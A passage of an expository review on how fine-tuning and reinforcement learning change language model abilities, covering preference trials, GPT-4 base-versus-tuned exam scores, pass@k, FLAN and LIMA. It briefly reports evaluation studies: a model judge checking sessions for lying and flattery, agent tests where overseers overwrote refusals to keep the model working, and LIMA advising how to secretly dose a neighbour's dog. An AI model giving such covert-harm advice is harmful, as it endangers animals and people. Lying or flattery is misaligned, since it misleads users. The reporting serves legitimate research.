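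Experts are more likely than casual users to notice errors, so their preferences are more likely to reflect accuracy. In Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, which covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, specialists compared that model with the older Claude 3 Opus in their own fields. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's win rate reached 82% in law. This comparison has the same limitation as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, because the two models differ in more than their fine-tuning.

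Trials can also replace the overall verdict with a rubric, a list of specific questions about each answer. OpenAI used one alongside its preference trial in 2022. Labellers recorded whether an answer attempted the right task, obeyed explicit constraints and, where the prompt supplied all the necessary information, invented anything. InstructGPT invented material in 21% of such cases and GPT-3 in 41%. This result is more useful than a win rate for deciding what fine-tuning changed because it identifies a particular improvement, though it still depends on the labellers noticing the inventions.

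Developers now use models to apply such criteria at a scale that would be expensive with people. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with its recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, and had another AI model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as lying and flattery. Fatigue does not affect a model judge, but the model may have learned the same preferences as the people whose feedback trained it. In Anthropic's 2022 study, the largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, but a reward model was also misled by the false account of presidential elections.

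### Preferred answers and underlying ability

People prefer tuned answers by a wide margin. An 85% win rate is far outside sampling error, and InstructGPT kept its advantage with new raters and with prompts written for the model it was compared against. These trials don't show whether the tuned model can do anything new, because a rater usually sees one answer from each model and cannot tell what either would have written on another attempt or with another prompt.

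In a published example, Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what a list was for in a short computer program. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, as in an exam, while InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation. Any rater would choose InstructGPT's response, but GPT-3 did answer the question in about half of its attempts.

Fine-tuning can make people prefer a model's answers while weakening a relevant ability. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 over 100 times its size. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size.

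## Tests of the same model before and after fine-tuning

A test with known answers can show whether fine-tuning changed how many problems a model gets right, which a preference trial cannot. The test has to be run on both versions, and the base version needs a prompt that makes the task clear. OpenAI ran such a test on GPT-4 and gave a few outside researchers access to the base model or an early version. Researchers who work with open models have also counted how many problems each version solves in hundreds of attempts.

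### GPT-4 on exams

In an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI compared base GPT-4 with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially change what the base model can do.

Scores on single exams moved much more than the average:

| Exam | Questions | Base | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
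|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry (US school exam) | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +7 |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admissions) | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| SAT Math (college admissions) | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9% | 84.1% | −3 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | About −35 |

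Thirteen scores rose and fifteen fell, by an average of 5.5 points in either direction. Chance could explain most of these changes. The ten-point gain on GRE Quantitative amounts to four questions, and a score of about 60% on a 40-question test has a standard error of nearly eight points. The changes also follow no clear pattern by subject. AMC 10 and AMC 12 are mathematics contests in the same series, but the tuned model did worse on one and better on the other.

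The average gives a 25-question contest the same weight as a 1,080-question medical test. Weighting every question equally instead makes little difference. The tuned model then answers about eight fewer questions correctly than the base model, out of more than 3,300.

OpenAI showed both the base and fine-tuned models several solved problems from a similar exam, each with an explanation and an answer letter. The model then wrote an explanation for the new problem and chose a letter. This prompt gets a base model to answer exam questions, which is much of what instruction tuning would otherwise do. The comparison therefore shows that fine-tuning added almost nothing to GPT-4's exam performance once a good prompt let the model use the ability it already had.

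OpenAI left the exams' free-response questions out of the comparison. It had given them to the tuned model mostly as plain instructions, and it explained that this method probably benefits from the ability to follow instructions, which would make the comparison unequal. The omission is defensible, since a base model might respond to an essay task by writing more tasks, but it means OpenAI published results only for the format in which a base model has the smallest disadvantage. The gap would probably have been far larger than 0.3 points with plain requests.

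### GPT-4 on medical questions

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reported a small but consistent loss after fine-tuning. The team, from Microsoft and OpenAI, tested both versions of GPT-4 on official practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and on public sets of medical questions. The models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, and the software blocked every token that was not a valid option. The team tested each version once with five solved examples in the prompt and once with none.

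| Questions | Base, five examples | Tuned, five examples | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE self-assessment, Step 1 | 86.7% | 85.2% | 85.4% | 83.5% |
| USMLE self-assessment, Step 2 | 91.5% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 84.8% |
| USMLE self-assessment, Step 3 | 85.2% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 81.3% |
| USMLE sample exam, Step 1 | 85.7% | 85.7% | 84.9% | 80.7% |
| USMLE sample exam, Step 2 | 85.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.7% |
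| USMLE sample exam, Step 3 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| MedQA, US questions, five options | 82.3% | 78.6% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| PubMedQA | 77.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 75.2% |
| MedMCQA | 73.7% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 92.7% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.0% |

Nori and colleagues put the base model's advantage at 3 to 5%. They published results for 18 sets of questions, including the ten above. Without examples, the base model did better on all 18, by an average of 3.7 points. With five examples, it did better on 16, and its average lead across all 18 was 2.5 points.

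Oddly, the base model's lead was larger without examples, where a tuned model should benefit most from its training. But the ability to follow instructions gave no advantage on this test. The prompt ended where the answer letter belonged and the software allowed only a letter, so even a model that could not follow instructions would have produced a valid answer.

OpenAI's own table supports the finding. On the medical self-assessment, by far its largest exam, the base model was also ahead, by 3.2 points, even though the models could write explanations. But on three sommelier exams with 979 questions in total, the tuned model was ahead by about two points, so the loss was not general. The loss might be connected with the special training OpenAI gave GPT-4 on requests for medical advice, but neither team tested this. It was small compared with the difference between model generations. On the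 USMLE self-assessment with five examples, tuned GPT-4 scored 86.7% and GPT-3.5 scored 53.6%.

### An early and a later GPT-4 as agents

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave GPT-4 tasks that take many more steps than exam questions, such as finding a password in a file system, making a phone call through an online service or setting up a Bitcoin wallet. At each step the model wrote down its reasoning and a command, then a program ran the command and showed the model the result. One agent used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. Another used an earlier version that OpenAI had given to outside testers before training it further for helpfulness and harmlessness.

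The launched version completed a few more of the 12 tasks. With the full set of tools it completed four, while no other agent in the study completed more than two. When a model refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue, so the result reflects the models' ability to do the tasks and not their willingness.

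Kinniment and colleagues call this only a possible example of fine-tuning improving an agent, with good reason. Each agent had one run at each task. The early version also had a much shorter context window, so its previous actions dropped out of the context sooner. It also may not have been a base model, since the researchers knew only that it had received less fine-tuning. Still, an improvement is plausible, because an agent has to produce a valid command dozens of times in a row, and a small improvement in following a format adds up over a long task.

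### Truthfulness and calibration

Fine-tuning changed GPT-4 far more on TruthfulQA, which pairs questions with false answers that people often repeat. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the version after RLHF did much better. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, the tuned model chose "yes" instead of repeating the proverb that you can't. But when asked for the surname of a guitarist named Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins.

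The training objectives help to explain the improvement. Pre-training rewards predicting the words that usually come next, such as "new tricks" after "you can't teach an old dog". RLHF rewards the answer that a labeller considers right. GPT-4 presumably had the relevant facts before RLHF and learned to prefer them to the familiar phrase, so the improvement is mainly a change in behaviour. However, OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data included questions from TruthfulQA. RLHF also doesn't guarantee such a gain, since the smallest InstructGPT model did not make one.

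Calibration got worse after fine-tuning. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Researchers check this with a calibration plot. They sort a model's answers into bins by probability, then plot each bin's average probability on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Suppose a model gave 200 answers a probability of about 75%. If 150 are correct, the point lies on the diagonal, which represents perfect calibration. If only 120 are correct, the point lies below the diagonal, at 60%, and the model is overconfident.

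OpenAI drew calibration plots for a subset of MMLU, using the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal, which represents perfect calibration. Calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

This is roughly what one would expect from the two objectives. If B is the correct answer to 70% of questions that look alike to the model, the model minimizes cross-entropy loss by giving B a probability of 0.7. If it instead gets a point for each correct answer, it scores highest by always choosing B. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, and only the KL penalty counteracts this.

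The tuned model's probabilities were still somewhat informative. On the USMLE questions, Nori and colleagues found that answers the released GPT-4 chose with an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. The GPT-4 result shows that a tuned model can be fairly well calibrated in at least one field. The comparison doesn't show that tuning improved calibration, because the two models had different base models.

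These plots also measure only the network's internal probabilities, which most users never see. Fine-tuning can make those probabilities less reliable while improving how well a model's answers express uncertainty, as the change from Claude 2 to Claude 2.1 suggests.

### Counting success over many attempts

All the tests so far gave each model one attempt at a question, so they cannot separate new ability from greater reliability, as pass@k is meant to do. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

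pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is about 96%. A user who asks once would probably conclude that the model cannot solve the problem, even though 64 samples would almost certainly include a solution.

In practice p is unknown, so researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n answers and counting the number c that are correct. The estimate is the share of all possible selections of k answers from the n that contain at least one correct answer. This equals 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten answers, two of them correct, 56 of the 252 possible selections of five contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

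Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for larger k. For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time, then after training solve one 90% of the time and the other never. Average pass@1 would rise from 5% to 45%, but average pass@64 would fall from 96% to 50%.

The measure is less reliable when answers are easy to guess. Every answer in the American mathematics contest AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Researchers therefore need to read the reasoning as well as check the answer. At extremely large k the measure becomes meaningless, since random tokens would eventually form a proof.

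### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The most influential use of pass@k is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image questions with checkable answers. The mathematics models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, had gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The others had been instruction-tuned first.

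With one attempt, the trained models scored much higher. As the number of attempts (k) grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the largest base model led by about nine points at k = 128. The base models did this without worked examples in their prompts, although they often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

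The researchers also followed a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, as they trained it with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
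| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the first 150 steps raised first-attempt accuracy by 15 points and lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised first-attempt accuracy by only three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. Much of the decline in pass@256 thus came late in training, when the model was still improving quickly on problems it had practised but had almost stopped improving on others. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the new problems. Their data are stronger evidence that reinforcement learning did little to expand the range of problems the model could solve than that it must shrink that range.

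The same pattern appears in individual problems. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, which are practically impossible to solve by guessing, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

Guessing does not explain the mathematics result either. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The evidence from AIME is more limited. There the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six problems, and the trained model to four of six.

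They considered whether the trained models lost only because their answers had become less varied. They raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling until its answers were as varied as the base model's, but this only narrowed the gap a little.

These findings fit the theoretical result that reward training reweights answers the starting model could already give. Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, did widen the range of solvable problems in the study. A distilled seven-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every k.

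#### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model also fails if it runs out of space before it answers, regardless of what it knows. Yang (2026) separated this problem from the others in *What Outcome RL Buys*, which compared 20 published models, with up to 32 billion parameters, with the models from which their reinforcement learning had started. All the starting models could already write long chains of reasoning, so they had been through earlier post-training, and the comparison isolates the last stage.

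Yang sampled eight answers to each physics and mathematics problem under several length limits, then divided the gain at the first attempt into three parts. Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer within the limit, and reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the trained model's success on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts but got every one wrong, minus the starting model's success on problems where the trained model did the same. He subtracted the second figure because, with only eight attempts, either model can fail every one by bad luck.

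Under tight limits of roughly 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On problems Yang selected because the trained models did better at the lower limit, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%, but the starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Sixteen of the 20 models had trained under limits that rarely cut their starting models short. All sixteen became more reliable on physics, by about three points on average.

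Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Only a trained model had solved 144 of the physics problems, and just 3.5% of these, about five problems, remained in this group after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. His definition is strict because it treats every problem that the starting model failed to finish as a matter of behaviour. A model that cannot find a short enough route to the answer may lack a skill, and Yang concedes that finishing and knowledge are not fully separable.

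#### Evidence that the range can grow

Other researchers report real expansion. The best-known case is ProRL, a project that continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL steadily solved more problems on some difficult programming tasks and on tasks unlike its training data, but reached a plateau on others. Yang's 20 models included a later version, ProRL v2, and he found that its entire gain on physics at its own training limit came from finishing more answers. He did not test the kinds of task on which ProRL had shown expansion, so his result doesn't refute the original report.

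Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that the answer depends on the task. They trained an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. Some questions, such as one about the nationality of a film's director, required two searches, with the second using the result of the first. Because extra attempts with a single search cannot replace the second step, they varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each.

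The starting model solved 77 of 100 such questions when given 64 attempts and up to five rounds of searching. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, including five it had missed before, but it failed one it had previously solved. Supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems reduced the number to 73. The lead of the model trained with reinforcement learning over the starting model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found.

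The numbers are too small to settle much. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the same model gained three problems and lost three, which indicates how many results can change by chance. The evidence for a difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning is stronger. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after supervised fine-tuning, a split that chance would produce about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning had favoured strategies the model already used, and had mostly improved how it combined the information it found. That is compatible with reweighting, even if the outcome looks like a new ability.

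#### Combining skills

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at single steps, which allows it to complete long solutions that the base model never produced. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly miss it. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete the solution in 36% of its attempts. Any practical test would then show a new ability, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

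Studies differ on whether training on simple problems teaches a model to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions with structures they had not seen in training. They first learned expressions that divide the calculation evenly, and they remained weak at some long, lopsided ones.

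*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on combined problems, in which the answer to one part supplied a number for the next. A four-billion-parameter model trained on two-part problems scored 69.4% on three-part ones, compared with 40.3% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the advantage was 20 points.

*OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills became good at each, often scoring above 69%, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required combining two of them. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

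The training data may explain much of this disagreement. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended two-part solutions to chains of three to five parts, but only if the earlier supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them it brought no improvement, even though the model had mastered each part. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with an earlier experiment, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had. Reinforcement learning may extend a way of combining skills more easily than it invents one, because it can reward only what the model at least occasionally tries. One proposed way around this limit is to train on problems in a suitable order, as in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026).

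Some of these experiments measure accuracy per attempt on harder problems instead of comparing which problems each model can solve given many attempts. They show that the training generalises, which would not be expected if it only reweighted practised answers. They do not by themselves show that the starting model could never have found the solutions.

#### The order of the stages

The narrowing may also depend on the training that came before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during training. They gave each copy supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning, or one followed by the other. Most of their tests used GSM8K.

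Supervised fine-tuning, when it came first, raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The reinforcement learning that followed raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised both measures substantially. Even after only four billion tokens of pre-training, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs at that stage failed to improve.

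Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on worked solutions to the same questions mostly refines those solutions, while a model without them has to explore. They attribute the narrowing to the usual order of training, not to reinforcement learning itself.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models had also gone directly from pre-training to reinforcement learning and still fell behind their base models at large k. The number of attempts may account for part of the difference. In the 2025 experiments, the base models often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up, so a test that stops at 32 could miss the point where the curves cross. The base models were also very different. A model that solves 2% of school problems on the first attempt has much more to gain at every k than Qwen2.5, which could already solve most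 competition problems in 256 attempts.

Direct reinforcement learning compared less well with supervised fine-tuning on harder competition problems. Adding ten billion tokens of mathematical and similar text to pre-training considerably increased the gain from reinforcement learning, while a model four times as large started from a higher score but gained no more than the smaller one. The gains from reinforcement learning thus depended heavily on what the model had learned in pre-training. On the school problems, supervised fine-tuning with about 23 different solutions to each question, instead of one, produced higher pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning did, which again shows the value of adding outside content.

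Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the models' scores on six general tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning barely lowered them. This agrees with the evidence that models forget less when they train on their own answers. Because the stages can have different effects, a single comparison of a base model with a finished product, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, can hide a loss in one stage and a gain in another.

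### How far the 2023 result still holds

OpenAI's exam result came from a model reportedly fine-tuned mainly with demonstrations and RLHF. Later work, including Tülu 3's flat scores on factual questions, gives little reason to doubt the result for that kind of training and for multiple-choice questions with a good prompt.

The GPT-4 result no longer holds for mathematics and programming scores. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, 450 steps of reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's first-attempt score on a standard set of 500 competition problems from 34.5% to 76.3%. Part of this gain came from easier access to abilities the base model already had, since it was tested without worked examples in its prompt and could solve 96.2% of the problems when allowed 256 attempts. But the gain is very large for someone who asks only once, and GPT-4's exam averages had no comparable increase.

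Most of the evidence from open models still suggests that a tuned model's ability to solve problems comes mainly from pre-training, rather than from tuning that put new problems within its reach. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters. Bansal and colleagues used models with one and four billion, and they leave open whether their findings apply to the largest models. Commercial developers also now spend far more on post-training than they did in 2023, and they train models on tasks with many more steps.

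Pass@k becomes less informative as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each of 200 steps right 95% of the time completes the task about once in 28,500 attempts, far more than any researcher could practically sample. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task about once in every seven or eight attempts.

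## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning data

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning measured the combined effect of all its post-training. To find out which training data causes which change, researchers fine-tune copies of one base model on different examples and give them all the same tests. They have varied the kind and number of examples and the facts in them.

### Tasks phrased as instructions

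Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, ran an early experiment with a model called FLAN. They fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on tasks from 62 existing datasets, such as translation and judging the tone of film reviews. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that stated the task in ordinary words. They sorted the datasets into 12 types and left the type being tested out of the fine-tuning data. For example, the copy of the model tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another was fine-tuned on neither that task nor paraphrasing, which the researchers considered too similar.

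FLAN did better than its base model on most datasets, although it was not fine-tuned on those types of task. The exceptions were mostly tasks that involve completing a sentence. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, FLAN beat the base model on only three. Pre-training already teaches a model to complete sentences, so an instruction adds little there. FLAN without worked examples in its prompt also generally did about as well as the base model with them, or better. Both results suggest that much of the gain came from easier access to existing ability. The small amount of fine-tuning data suggests the same, since it was about 246 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the size of the pre-training collection.

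The improvement might have come from training on many tasks, whether or not the data contained instructions. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained two more versions. The data for one contained only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court." The data for the other also included the names of the task and dataset before each input. Both versions did substantially worse than FLAN on unseen tasks, and the researchers concluded that training with instructions was crucial.

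Later experiments qualify that conclusion. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on answers alone, without the requests, and the models still followed instructions. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports the same for a similar method. Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on requests and answers from a single narrow field, such as poetry, and the models could still write recipes. A base model thus seems to have learned from pre-training how requests relate to answers, and fine-tuning on almost any answers brings this out. The FLAN result is compatible with this if training on inputs without instructions made the model worse at following them. A model trained to translate English sentences into French with no instruction to do so may have learned to ignore instructions, though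 nobody has tested this explanation on FLAN itself.

In the FLAN experiments, average scores on unseen tasks rose as the researchers increased the number of task types in training from one to seven, and had not levelled off at seven. Fine-tuning raised scores on unseen tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. The size at which fine-tuning begins to help is probably not fixed, since OpenAI's labellers preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. However, that trial measured the labellers' approval rather than task scores, and its training data resembled the test prompts more closely than FLAN's did.

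### A thousand examples

FLAN's training set had up to 30,000 examples from each dataset. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how few would be enough for a chat assistant. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. They took 750 of these examples from websites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, took 50 from a collection of academic tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

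The experiment tested what Zhou and colleagues called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for fine-tuning, teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In this view, a base model can continue a question in many ways, and fine-tuning selects the helpful reply. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

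Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude (the predecessor of Claude 2), 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained by RLHF. These models had different base models from LIMA, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning data. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, and this comparison does isolate the data, because Alpaca 65B had the same base model but was fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples.

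Zhou and colleagues then varied the data used to fine-tune the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA and used a ChatGPT model to grade the responses. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold did not improve the grades. Filtering the same source for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions from Stack Exchange also worked better than the same number of wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions, although the two sources differ in other ways too.

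None of the 1,000 examples first used to fine-tune LIMA was a conversation with several turns, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 such conversations and fine-tuning the base model again raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations cannot contain much general knowledge, so the base model must already have had most of what it needed to hold a conversation.

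LIMA did less well on safety. Its training set included 13 refusals or partial refusals of harmful requests, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user asked for something undetectable to put in a neighbour's dog's food, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a post on an online forum, objects that Zhou and colleagues published no benchmark scores and never defined what counts as sufficient tuning. The 80% safety rate, for example, may be too low for a public product even if it is sufficient for an experiment.

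### Why style saturates before accuracy

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, supplied the missing benchmarks. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of a task and then tested them on that task. The tasks were school mathematics, programming, following detailed instructions and "multihop" questions, in which the answer to one question is needed for the next. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

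P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 1.78, for example from 20% to about 36%. The law can hold only over a limited range, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Within the range tested, the curves for different models did not cross, so a better base model was still better after fine-tuning.

The researchers also fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on the LIMA data and compared it with copies trained on 1,000 examples of the tested task. GPT-4o chose between their answers.

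| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | GPT-4o prefers LIMA-tuned model | GPT-4o prefers task-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got far more answers wrong. This explains how LIMA's quality could level off while accuracy elsewhere kept rising. Zhou and colleagues measured helpfulness on open-ended requests. That measure depends heavily on style, which a few hundred good examples are enough to teach.

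An analysis of wrong answers supports this explanation. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o check each one for errors in formatting, reasoning and, in mathematics, arithmetic. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size. The total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors (R² = 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 on multihop questions) more closely than formatting errors (0.93 and 0.83).

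Rising accuracy doesn't prove their inference that models learn some capabilities after pre-training. The models may only have become more reliable at problems they could already solve, and only a comparison of pass@k could rule that out. The result does show that the additional examples improved more than the format of the answers.

Every model in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments went through its training set three times, so a set 100 times larger also meant about 100 times as many examples processed. Some of the gain they credit to more examples may therefore have come from more training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) separated these two effects for training on long worked solutions. With the number of updates held constant, repeating a small dataset many times worked substantially better than passing once through a large one. The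 paper leaves open why, and the best dataset size depended on the model and the data. LIMA was trained on each of its examples at least five times.

Raghavendra's later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs was closer to the original hypothesis. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reason in steps, though not always correctly. More examples help, but they are expensive for the marginal gains they bring.

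### Teaching facts after pre-training

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the examples contain facts that are new to the model, which neither LIMA nor the power law shows. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions such as who founded an organisation or where a place is.

They first had to find out what the model already knew. They asked it each question using ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind. For each prompt, they recorded the answer made of the most probable tokens and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They sorted the questions into four categories based on these answers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each category, using the same number of examples each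 time, and tested all the copies on a common set of other questions.

| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions | Test accuracy, training stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right with every prompt | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right with some prompts | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Right only in some random samples | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
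| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Prolonged training on unknown facts made the model give false answers to questions it could previously answer. On test questions from the highly known category, the copy trained on unknown facts answered 95.6% correctly when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data, by which point it had learned the new facts.

The model also learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed datasets, it reached its best test accuracy after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point, but it helped considerably if training continued. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results, in which K and U are the known and unknown examples learned so far, as fractions of the whole training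 set:

Test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

If half the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training set, so learning where an obscure place is could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

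The researchers then replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". The tuned model answered only 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, and false answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a false answer is. Anthropic reported a similar shift in Claude 2.1.

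#### Forgetting or learning to guess

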